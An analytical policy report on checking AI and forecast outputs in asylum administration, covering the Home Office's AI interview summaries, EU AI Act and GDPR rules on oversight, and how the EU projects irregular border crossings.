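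Asylum casework shows that rushing can create more work later. In 2023 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, introduced a two-hour limit for asylum interviews, with a possible extension. Tuckett reports that 17.7 per cent of interviews completed between October 2024 and June 2025 required another one, compared with 2.1 per cent at the time of a 2021 inspection, when there was no time limit. The Home Office had also recruited less skilled staff since that inspection, so the limit is probably not the only cause. Of 252 caseworkers surveyed about their managers' priorities, 84 per cent believed that managers put quantity first, and 2 per cent believed that they put quality first. An agency that measures only how quickly its reviewers approve forecasts may also end up putting quantity ahead of quality.

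### How many outputs to check

The agency can score every forecast automatically once the outcome is known. People should spend their time on faults that scoring does not reveal, such as a wrong input that happened to do no harm, an adjustment without a proper reason, or a briefing that left out the range. They should check every forecast that sets a budget or an obligation. For routine forecasts, they can check a random sample, whose size depends on how precisely the agency wants to know the share of faulty outputs:

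sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the share expected to be faulty and m is the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the agency expects 20 per cent to be faulty, it needs 246 checks for a margin of 5 percentage points and 683 for a margin of 3.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of outputs, unless the checks cover a large share of them. The NHS's A&E tool produces thousands of figures a day, and 246 checks a month would mean checking about eight a day. But that is only two per hospital trust each month, far too few to tell which trusts have a problem. An agency that wants results for each region needs a large enough sample in each, or has to concentrate its checks on the regions where a fault would do most harm.

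If checks on a sample of 150 outputs find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 2 per cent. Sampling measures how common faults are but doesn't remove those in the outputs nobody checked. If faults are common, the agency has to fix the system or check every output.

The checkers may be wrong too. Tuckett found that some asylum units did not carry out the required checks on their quality assessors. Where senior staff did carry out these checks, they rated only 38 per cent of the assessments satisfactory. Inspectors calculated that 54 per cent of asylum decisions in one year had met the quality standard, while the Home Office's figure was 62 per cent, and nobody could reconcile the two. One precaution is to have two people check some of the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts.

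### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office has a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide claims. The tool does not produce forecasts, but it shows how checking can change when a pilot becomes routine. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists checked every summary in the pilot before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or lacking information. The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any wider use.

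All asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published that October, reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but it bases its findings on ministers' answers and freedom of information replies.

The 0.3 per cent figure is uncertain. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that it compares 203 checks with an estimated 70,000 cases, not with a count of summaries. The estimate may be too high, since Tuckett reports that fewer than 50,000 cases were awaiting a first decision in late 2025. Even if there were only 20,000 summaries, the share checked would be 1 per cent, half the Home Office's 2 per cent target for routine sampling of asylum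 decisions, which it had already cut from 3.5 per cent.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 of the 203 summaries passed and 45 failed. This matches the 22 per cent failure rate reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, although both accounts come from the Home Office's own disclosures. The other 19 summaries are unexplained. Excluding them gives a failure rate of 24 per cent, and if all 19 had failed it would be 32 per cent.

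If the 203 summaries were a random sample, which the Home Office has not shown, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 22 per cent found faulty is 17 to 28 per cent. This is precise enough to show a serious problem, so the main weakness of the checking is that nearly all the faulty summaries went unchecked, rather than the size of the sample. If 22 per cent of 70,000 summaries were faulty, the experts found 45 out of about 15,500. Caseworkers could also report bad summaries to an inbox, but Illingworth writes that it received only seven reports in four months.

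The rate is well above the pilot's 9 per cent, but the two are not directly comparable because the definition of failure changed. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. In the later checks, a summary failed if experts considered it not useful for getting to know a case or gave it a low score for consistency. Experts also scored whether it left out the most important facts, but a summary could not fail for a low score on this. Asylum seekers, who are best placed to notice an omission, do not see the summaries.

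Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, had set out the Home Office's defence in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament on 28 April (Norris, 2026). He said that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence themselves, and that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. In another answer that day, he added that the department planned further evaluations. The two answers were inconsistent about whether the tool was already in operation.

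A caseworker who reads the whole transcript can catch a bad summary, but in the pilot, caseworkers with the tool spent 23 minutes (32 per cent) less on each transcript. Illingworth argues that they saved this time by using the summary in place of the record. They may also have read faster because the summary gave them a good overview. The pilot found no effect on the quality of decisions, but this is weak support for the present arrangement because specialists had already removed the faulty summaries.

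Monitoring can also stop without anyone having planned an end to it. In April, Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing a companion tool that searches policy documents about asylum seekers' home countries. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August his successor had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

If the Home Office had set a threshold in advance, it would have known what to do with its results. Yorke cites UK government guidance with an example threshold of more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs judged acceptable. The summary tool would miss that threshold, scoring 78 per cent even if all 19 unexplained summaries were acceptable. But 56 summaries went to a second review because they had failed or a checker had flagged them, and only 30 failed that review. If only those 30 count as failures, the tool scores 85 per cent and passes. An agency that hasn't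 defined failure beforehand can choose the definition that lets it keep the tool.

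## What the law requires

An agency that runs a release check on its asylum forecasts mostly does so by choice. Nearly all laws that require human oversight of automated systems apply to decisions about individuals, not forecasts of totals. More general duties, such as the duty to house asylum seekers, still apply to what officials do with the forecast.

Suppose Region B has 500 reception places. The agency's model forecasts that 400 people will need one, the ministry cuts the number of places to 400, and 500 people arrive. A hundred people have nowhere to sleep because of a forecast that contained no information about any of them. The rules below treat this case very differently from one in which a computer refuses a person's claim.

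### What counts as high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the most detailed of these laws. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content (reproduced in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*). A machine-learning model that forecasts asylum applications clearly qualifies. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude trivial predictors, such as the average of past sales that a shop uses to forecast demand. Forecasting asylum applications by repeating last month's figure would presumably fall outside the Act too. It is less clear whether the Act covers a conventional time-series model.

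Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product (or is itself such a product), or because its use appears in Annex III, a list that covers eight areas, from education to justice. In migration, asylum and border control, the list has four entries:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- systems that assess the risk a person poses, such as irregular migration;
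- systems that help to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits;
- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except by verifying travel documents.

All four concern natural persons, the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page gives examples of systems that fall inside and outside the entry on risk assessment. A system that aggregates data to detect migration trends and "anticipate flows" falls outside it, because nobody can identify a person from its output. A system that analyses past document fraud to guide staffing also falls outside it.

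Such a system can become high-risk if officials use its output differently. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system calculates how often travellers on each route overstay, and an ordinary rule-based program applies those rates to named travellers to decide whom to check. The two are high-risk only in combination. An agency that produces forecasts by nationality therefore needs to know whether a border service uses them in a screening tool.

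The forecast that led to Region B's lost places would not be high-risk under another entry, on public services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page explains that this entry covers systems that evaluate a person's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or that grant or deny them. The cut reduced a service, but the model did not evaluate anyone's eligibility. If software then ranked the 500 arrivals to decide who got the 400 places, that software would be high-risk.

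A few forecasts that are not about individuals can still be high-risk, because Annex III also covers safety components of critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarified that a system used solely for service efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A demand forecast that helps a utility buy cheap electricity is therefore probably not a safety component, but a water pressure forecast that operators use to prevent a dangerous burst could be one.

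### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A use on the list is not always high-risk. *High risk AI systems*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not significantly affect the outcome of a decision. Under Article 6(3), the system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

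The exemption for preparatory tasks matters only for systems on the list. An agency's forecast is not on it, so the agency does not need to call the forecast "preparatory" on the grounds that a minister takes the decision. The exemption matters more for casework tools. The European Commission treats neutral summaries of asylum interviews as preparatory, but not a system that introduces elements absent from the applicant's statements. It is unclear whether a tool that does this only by mistake would lose the exemption, which would be important if an EU country used a tool like the Home Office's.

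A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes into use and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the register entry but kept both duties.

### The proposal to list migration forecasting

Annex III does not list migration forecasting. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had four migration entries, none of which covered forecasts. In 2022 a coalition of organisations called, in Statewatch's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*, for the annex to include all AI systems used in migration, which would have covered forecasting.

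On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament (2024) adopted its amendments to the proposal. Amendment 737 would have added to the high-risk list systems that public authorities or EU agencies use for "forecasting or prediction of trends related to migration movement and border crossing". PICUM, a network that defends the rights of undocumented migrants, reported in its *AI Act* that campaigners welcomed the change. But Parliament's version also made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm, so an agency could still have argued that its forecasting system posed no such risk.

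The entry on migration-trend forecasting was dropped during negotiations with the Council, which represents national governments. The adjacent entry, Amendment 736, was kept, so the final Act covers systems that detect, recognise or identify people at borders, with an exception for checks on travel documents. Recital 60, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, introduces the migration entries but does not mention forecasts or explain their absence. The 2026 amendments did not change Annex III, so migration-trend forecasting is still not a high-risk use.

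Two lighter provisions apply to AI systems of every risk level, including those that produce forecasts. Article 4 requires organisations to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. Since 2026 it has stated explicitly that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A new Article 4a allows an agency to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct a bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must first establish that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

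Article 4a permits, but does not require, tests that could show an agency whether its forecasts are too low for people fleeing persecution over their sexuality. It specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", a feedback effect.

### What Article 14 would demand of a forecast

Articles 14 and 26 contain the Act's main rules on oversight. They do not bind an agency that only forecasts totals, though it can adopt them voluntarily. Parliament's amendment would have extended them to migration forecasts.

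Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The provider, who develops a system or has it developed, must supply it in a form that people can effectively oversee. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For Region B's forecast, they might mean the following:

| The overseer must be able to | For Region B |
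|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | See the region's mean error and coverage every month |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Write a first estimate before seeing the model's |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know the forecast range and whom the total includes |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Have a tested fallback and the authority to use it |
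| Intervene or stop the system safely | Hold the figure, or withdraw it from everyone who received it |

The last row fits forecasts badly. A "stop" button can halt a system that screens travellers all day, but a forecasting model has usually finished running before anyone reads its output, so officials need a way to stop the forecast from being used.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but this does not guarantee that they will catch its errors. The evidence on officials who review machine advice gives reason to doubt that many would. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the official has an override, but only an experiment would show whether officials use it when they should.

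### The public body's duties under Article 26

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An agency that builds its own model and puts it into service is both provider and deployer, and would have the duties of both. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This would rule out leaving Region B to the junior analyst who knows the forecast is too low but can only send an email about it.

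The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. If this duty applied, a year of forecasts that left people without beds would be a strong reason to suspend a model.

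Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be too short for an annual forecast, because the agency could delete the log before it knew the outcome. Public bodies must check that a high-risk system is in the EU database and may not use it if it isn't. They must also tell people when a listed system makes or assists decisions about them. This last duty would have little meaning for a forecast of, for example, next year's asylum applications, because the agency cannot notify people who have not yet applied.

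### Timetable, guidelines and standards

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the high-risk duties were due to begin two years later for the uses in Annex III. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which the EU adopted in July 2026, less than a month before the deadline. The European Union gave as its reasons the late arrival of technical standards and guidance, and the late appointment of national authorities. These are the dates now:

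| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on harmful practices; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, with exceptions |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems |

As the last row shows, public bodies have a long grace period. If an authority introduces a system in November 2027 to score visa applicants and does not significantly change its design, the authority and the provider have until August 2030 to comply.

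The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline for final guidelines. The example about anticipating flows comes from this draft. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026) explains that the Commission presents the draft on its information platform. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

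The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so even the final version will not bind the courts. The exclusion of aggregate forecasts still looks secure because it follows from the wording of Annex III. Separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and deployers' duties are still to come and should explain oversight in more detail.

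Technical standards are also late. A provider that follows an official European standard under the Act is presumed to comply. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on several subjects, including human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. In October 2025 the two bodies set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aim to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

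The draft European standard that was to cover human oversight has since changed. The Serbian standards institute's entry for it, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), has the subtitle "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but the version released for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has only "Logging". Oversight will presumably get its own part, but an agency that wants to follow an official European standard on oversight cannot rely on this draft.

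### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent or authorised by law. People must still have safeguards in these cases. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the safeguards include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

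The word "solely" once seemed to leave a large gap, because one organisation could produce a score automatically and let another take the formal decision. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained only the general method, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that the bank had taken the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the bank could not explain it.

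Region B resembles the SCHUFA case in that the agency produces a number, the ministry draws strongly on it, and each can say the other is responsible. But SCHUFA's score was about one identifiable person and used that person's data, while neither the regional forecast nor the ministry's cut is about a particular person. The judgment extends the meaning of "decision" but still requires the decision to concern an individual.

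Other parts of the GDPR may still apply earlier in the process. Analysts who train the model on individual asylum files are processing personal data and need a legal basis and proper security. Under the GDPR's recitals, the aggregate results of statistical work are not personal data, and nobody may use them to support measures against a particular person. But an aggregate can reveal individuals if the group is small, so a forecast for a village with a single family from Eritrea would need more care than a national total.

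The people without beds may have a stronger claim under asylum law. Two asylum seekers sued Ireland for leaving them without housing, and in August 2025 the Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape liability by arguing that an influx of people had temporarily exhausted its housing. Region B's hundred people could therefore seek damages without knowing that the forecast existed. But they could do so only after the harm had occurred, and the claim would not give anyone the right to inspect the model.

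### Rules outside the EU

Four other sets of rules differ in what triggers them and in what they require of a human overseer:

| Rules | Trigger | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision about a person, without meaningful human involvement | Intervention on request |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A system used in an administrative decision | Final decision by a person at the two highest impact levels |
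| US memorandum M-25-21 | Output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Trained overseers who can intervene |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Use of AI that may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Oversight suited to the context and risk |

The UK Act replaced Article 22 in British law. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and any assessment of this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Approving every refusal without reading it is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement. The Act also loosened the rules, so organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

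None of this covers Region B's cut, even if nobody read the forecast properly, because the cut is not a decision about a particular person. British equality law comes closer, because it requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when they make policy, with some exceptions for immigration functions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. By the same reasoning, a British authority that cut places based on a forecast might have to show that it had considered errors affecting particular groups.

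Canada's directive requires federal departments to assess an automated system's impact before using it, publish the assessment and assign the system to one of four levels. The scale covers harm to communities as well as to individuals, so it could reflect the damage in Region B quite well. However, the directive probably does not apply to the forecast. It defines an administrative decision as one that affects legal rights, privileges or interests, which might include a cut in places. But its duties to explain a decision and offer a way to challenge it are written for cases where the department can identify the client.

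The US rules fit the case better. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, an individual's or entity's access to housing or critical government services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and offer affected people a remedy. If a federal agency cut shelter places for unaccompanied children mainly because of an AI forecast, these requirements would arguably apply.

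The agency could reply that the forecast was only one of many considerations. Its chief AI officer could also waive individual requirements in writing. The memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch and gives the children no new right to sue.

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Leaving asylum seekers destitute can violate their human rights, so Region B's forecast would probably fall within the convention's scope. The convention requires states to identify and reduce risks to human rights and to provide for oversight and accountability. It leaves most of the details to the states that ratify it and does not specify, for example, how many months of biased forecasts would be unacceptable.

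### Whether forecasts should be high-risk

Supporters of an extension can start from the Commission's reasons for regulating AI in migration, which are that the people affected are often vulnerable and depend on what the authorities do, so the systems need to be accurate, non-discriminatory and transparent. The same reasons apply to the people without beds in Region B. A faulty forecast can also harm more people at once than a faulty risk score, perhaps a hundred instead of one traveller, and none of them receives a decision they can appeal.

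Extending the high-risk duties would also address changes of use. An agency may build a forecast to plan beds and later pass it to a border service, when nobody may remember the warnings that came with it. If the duties applied from the start, documentation and logs would already exist. The extra cost would be modest for an agency that already runs a release check, but much higher for one that doesn't.

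The law regulates credit scores, even though a bank can ignore them, because banks seldom do. Those scores would be exempt under one argument against extension, which is that the harm comes from the ministry's decision because the ministry could have kept 500 places whatever the forecast.

A better objection is that the AI Act applies only to AI. Sweden's forecast for 2027 changed by 23,000 applications because of one assumption about policy, and the Act would not have covered the same assumption in a simple calculation. If only machine-learning forecasts carried high-risk duties, an agency could avoid those duties by going back to a cruder method or an expert's guess, even if that made its forecasts worse. Parliament's entry was also broad enough to include a border post's weekly staffing forecast, where the duties might be a greater burden than the errors.

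An extension might also bring less openness than campaigners hope, because the Act puts the register entries for high-risk migration systems in a non-public section of the database. Regulators would learn more about the forecast, but a municipality that wanted to challenge it would not.

The Commission could revive Parliament's idea without a new law. Under Article 7, it can add uses to Annex III in areas the annex already covers, if their risks are at least as great as those of existing entries. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Annex III covers migration but not government revenue, so the Commission could not add budget forecasts this way.

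A narrower rule would base duties on how a forecast is used. A public body that used a forecast to set a legal obligation or the supply of an essential service would have to publish the forecast's past errors by region, name a responsible owner and record every adjustment. The rule would cover Region B's cut and Sweden's housing formula but not routine staff rotas. It would apply to any forecasting method, including spreadsheets and expert judgement, so the EU could not introduce it through Annex III. It would belong in laws on asylum reception or public budgets. EU asylum law already requires the Commission to produce a yearly migration projection.

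## How the EU forecasts irregular border crossings and where people shape the result

Regulation 2024/1351, part of the Pact on Migration and Asylum that the EU adopted in May 2024, requires the European Commission to publish a report on asylum and migration by 15 October each year. The report must include a projection for the coming year, including how many people the Commission expects to arrive by sea. This projection is used in setting national governments' obligations. Alongside the report, the Commission decides which member states are under "migratory pressure" and proposes how much the other states should do to help them. The Council of national ministers then decides the amount.

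The help goes into an annual solidarity pool. A state can take over asylum applicants from a country under pressure (relocation), pay money, or provide staff and equipment. Its fair share depends on its population and economic output. The pool for 2026 was 21,000 relocations or €420 million, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Migration and asylum*. The reference level for 2027 is 30,000 relocations or €600 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* (2026). Both work out at €20,000 per relocation. Before any deduction, a state with a fair share of 5 per cent would owe 1,050 relocations or €21 million for 2026, and 1,500 relocations or €30 million for 2027.

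### The first two cycles

The Commission launched the first cycle on 11 November 2025, nearly four weeks after the deadline, as the refugee network ECRE notes in *First Annual Migration Management Cycle*. The second began on 6 November 2026, three weeks late, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches second Annual Migration Management Cycle* (2026). These delays leave little time to question a projection. In 2025 the states held their first pledging meeting a week after the report. In 2026 ministers reached a political agreement on 3 December, 27 days after the report, according to the Council's *Pact on migration and asylum* (2026).

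In both years the Commission found Cyprus, Greece, Italy and Spain to be under migratory pressure. These states can draw on the pool and need not deliver their own contributions. For the first year, the European Commission's *The European Annual Asylum and Migration Report (2025)* (2025) mostly cites figures for the 12 months to June 2025 as reasons. Greece had more than 60,000 irregular crossings and more than 70,000 asylum applications, the most in the EU relative to its population and economy. Italy and Spain each received about 40 per cent of the nearly 97,000 people who came ashore after rescues at sea. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lists nations under migratory pressure as illegal crossings decline sharply* (2026), the Commission based Spain's classification a year later on the overall situation and an incident in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast.

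The classification leaves room for judgement. The Commission's list of states "at risk" of pressure grew from 12 to 15 between the two cycles, although irregular crossings fell by more than a third in the first half of 2026. Even a perfect forecast of crossings would be a poor guide to a state's classification, which also depends on asylum applications, movements between member states, protection for Ukrainians and the risk that Russia or Belarus will push migrants across a border.

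Six states obtained deductions for 2027 because of the cumulative effects of migration in recent years. Bulgaria will contribute 10 relocations, and Austria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia and Poland will contribute nothing.

### What the projection can change

The Commission classifies states mainly on the past year's figures, so an error in the projection should have little effect on which states receive help. It could affect how much they receive, because the Commission has to consider the report's findings, including the projection, when it works out what the states under pressure need. A Council of the EU document on the 2026 pool assesses "projected solidarity needs" and cites the projection.

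So far the legal minimum seems to have mattered more than the forecast. According to Agence Europe's *Pact on Migration and Asylum*, the pact commits the EU to at least 30,000 relocations or €600 million a year, and the 2027 reference level matches this minimum. The 2026 pool was 70 per cent of the minimum, probably because the pact began to apply on 12 June 2026, with 56 per cent of the year left. In its *Questions and answers on the First Annual Migration Management Cycle*, the Commission accepted that the Council might allow for the shorter period. The Commission kept its proposed figures confidential at the time, so it is hard to tell how far the projection influenced them.

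Governments then decide what they will contribute. Euronews' *EU to relocate just 1,283 asylum seekers in 2026* (2026) puts relocations in the pact's first year at about 6 per cent of that year's reference number of 21,000. Euronews' *EU reduces migration solidarity to 11,000 relocations* (2026) puts the figure for 2027 at about 11,000 and reports that the four states under pressure will receive less support than the Commission proposed. States can also contribute money or staff, so relocations alone do not measure the shortfall, but the gap between 1,283 and 21,000 is larger than any plausible forecasting error.

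The projection would matter more if arrivals rose sharply, because it could then justify a pool above the minimum. A forecast that was too low just before a surge would do the most harm.

### The first projection and what happened in 2026

The Commission published only the direction of its first projection and classified the separate document containing the figures as restricted. It expected irregular arrivals in 2026 to be lower than in 2024 on all the main routes, with the Central Mediterranean still the busiest. It also expected asylum applications to keep falling.

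Both expectations look right so far. Crossings fell by more than a third in the first half of 2026. Asylum applications fell by 17 per cent to about 332,000, the lowest first-half total since 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *EU asylum claims drop 17% as backlogs persist and recognition rates fall* (2026).

This was an easy test. By November 2025 the Commission already knew that crossings in the 12 months to June had been 35 per cent lower than in the previous 12 months. If 2025 as a whole was 35 per cent below 2024, crossings would have had to rise by more than half in 2026 to prove the projection wrong. A forecast that repeated the latest figure would also have passed. Some of the wording was also hard to contradict, such as the Commission's expectation that numbers on the Central Mediterranean route would "stabilise or decline further".

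A better test would compare the outcome on each route with the minimum and maximum in the restricted document. The outcomes will be public, because Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, publishes monthly figures by route. It should publish the December 2026 figures in February or March 2027. Only people with access to the restricted document will be able to make the comparison.

The Commission attributed the expected fall partly to the EU's cooperation with countries of origin and transit, stronger borders and action against smugglers. These may well be real causes, but the Commission was forecasting the success of its own policies, which gives it a reason to welcome a low figure. A state under pressure benefits from a high figure, which supports a larger pool, while a state that has to contribute benefits from a low one. These interests are not evidence that anyone has distorted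 the projection, but they are a reason to look closely at the points where people can change it.

### What Frontex counts

The projection uses a method from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts* (Bosco, Minora and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the centre designed for this purpose. The model uses Frontex's monthly counts since January 2009 to forecast what EU documents call illegal border crossings on five routes: the Central, Eastern and Western Mediterranean, the Western Balkans, and the West African route to the Canary Islands.

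Each count is the number of times border guards detected someone crossing between official crossing points. It leaves out people who cross unseen and can include the same person more than once. Someone who lands in Greece, leaves the EU overland and re-enters through Croatia may be counted on both the Eastern Mediterranean and the Western Balkan routes, so adding up the routes overstates the number of people.

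Detections also depend on what the guards do. The Channel is not one of the five routes, but it shows this clearly because the Commission gives both attempts and arrivals. According to Frontex data, there were more than 72,000 irregular exits from France towards the UK in the 12 months to June 2025, 15 per cent more than a year before. French authorities stopped 40 per cent of these attempts, and successful crossings rose by about 35 per cent. These figures imply that the authorities stopped about 49 per cent of attempts in the previous year. A forecaster who looked only at detections would have missed more than half of the rise in arrivals.

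Crossings also don't measure the demand for beds. Cyprus had almost 3,000 crossings but more than 5,000 asylum applications, because people can also enter legally and then apply. The model doesn't separate land from sea borders, although the regulation specifically calls for figures on arrivals by sea. People have to make that split afterwards and divide each route's total among the states on it.

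The counts arrive two to three months late. If the latest figures available in November 2025 were for August, the forecast for December 2026 extended 16 months past the data, including four months before the target year began.

### How an expectation becomes a number

An earlier version of the model relied on data about the causes of migration and forecast six months ahead. Bosco and colleagues found that it was not consistently accurate, because timely signals of sudden change were hard to find. Their new version asks people for that signal instead. Analysts state what they expect on each route over the coming months, drawing on conflicts, economic conditions, smuggling and measures against it. The team summarises their views and turns them into a number called the class:

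- 0 ("stable") if monthly crossings are below one standard deviation;
- 0.5 ("moderately unstable") if they are between one and two standard deviations;
- 1 ("unstable") if they are at least two standard deviations.

The standard deviation is calculated from past figures for the same calendar month. If it is 4,000 for July on some route, a July with 3,000 crossings is in class 0, one with 6,000 is in class 0.5, and one with 9,000 is in class 1.

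Measuring from zero works better here than measuring from the average, as many statistical rules do. Most months have few crossings and a few have very many, roughly following an exponential distribution. In that distribution the average equals the standard deviation, so no month can be more than one standard deviation below average, and measuring from the average would leave the lowest class empty. Measuring from zero puts about 63 per cent of months in class 0, 23 per cent in class 0.5 and 14 per cent in class 1.

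The real data are more lopsided. On the Western Balkan route, 153 of 182 past months are in class 0 and only nine are in class 0.5. On the Eastern Mediterranean route, class 1 contains only one past observation for each of eleven calendar months, presumably from the crisis of 2015–16, so the model has a single example of an unstable July to learn from.

One extreme year also raises the standard deviation, which raises the limit of what counts as stable. In the example above, crossings could double from 1,500 to 3,000 and remain in class 0, yet a doubling would fill most reception centres. An analyst may take "stable" to mean something quite different.

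The team can also enter values other than 0, 0.5 and 1 for the class. For example, it can enter 0.2 if analysts expect low arrivals but see signs of trouble, or a number above 1 if they expect more crossings than ever before.

### From the class to a range

Bosco and colleagues describe the model's inputs as the year, the month and the class. The model receives the month as a position on a circle, so that December is next to January. The year and month give it the long-term trend and the season. Information about whether next summer will be unusually busy has to come mainly from the class, and therefore from people.

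The forecasting itself takes five steps:

1. The team trains neural networks, which adjust many internal weights until their outputs match past crossings. Each starts from random weights, so networks trained on the same data give different forecasts.
2. It discards the weaker networks in several rounds and keeps 100.
3. For each future month, it removes the lowest and highest tenth of the 100 forecasts.
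4. It builds 10,000 artificial years by drawing a forecast at random for each month, and adds up the twelve months of each year.
5. It reports the smallest and largest of the 10,000 totals as the forecast range.

If the smallest total is 41,000 and the largest 47,000, the forecast for the route is 41,000 to 47,000. This range has no stated probability. An official who wants to plan for the 75th percentile, because a shortage of beds is worse than a surplus, cannot work it out from the minimum and maximum.

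The range also shows only how far the networks' forecasts differ from each other, not how far past forecasts were from the actual figures. If all 100 networks share a mistake, such as a class that is too low, their forecasts can be close together and still be wrong.

Drawing each month separately probably narrows the range further. If the networks' forecasts for each month have a standard deviation of 300 and the draws are independent, high months partly cancel low ones, and the yearly totals have a standard deviation of 300 × √12, or about 1,040. But a network that is too high in January may be too high all year. If each network's error were the same every month, adding up its twelve forecasts would give yearly totals with a standard deviation of 3,600. An alternative would be to base the range on the errors in hindcasts.

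### The validation

Bosco and colleagues tested the model on the 43 months from February 2021 to August 2024. They trained it on data up to January 2021, forecast the next 12 months, moved everything forward by one month and repeated this until they had 32 forecasts per route. These are the results:

| Route | Outcomes inside the range | Average distance from the range when outside |
|---|---|---|
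| Western Mediterranean | 30 of 32 | 1,400 |
| Central Mediterranean | 22 of 32 | 7,100 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 28 of 32 | 1,500 |
| Western Balkans | 19 of 32 | 12,200 |
| West African | 20 of 32 | 4,200 |

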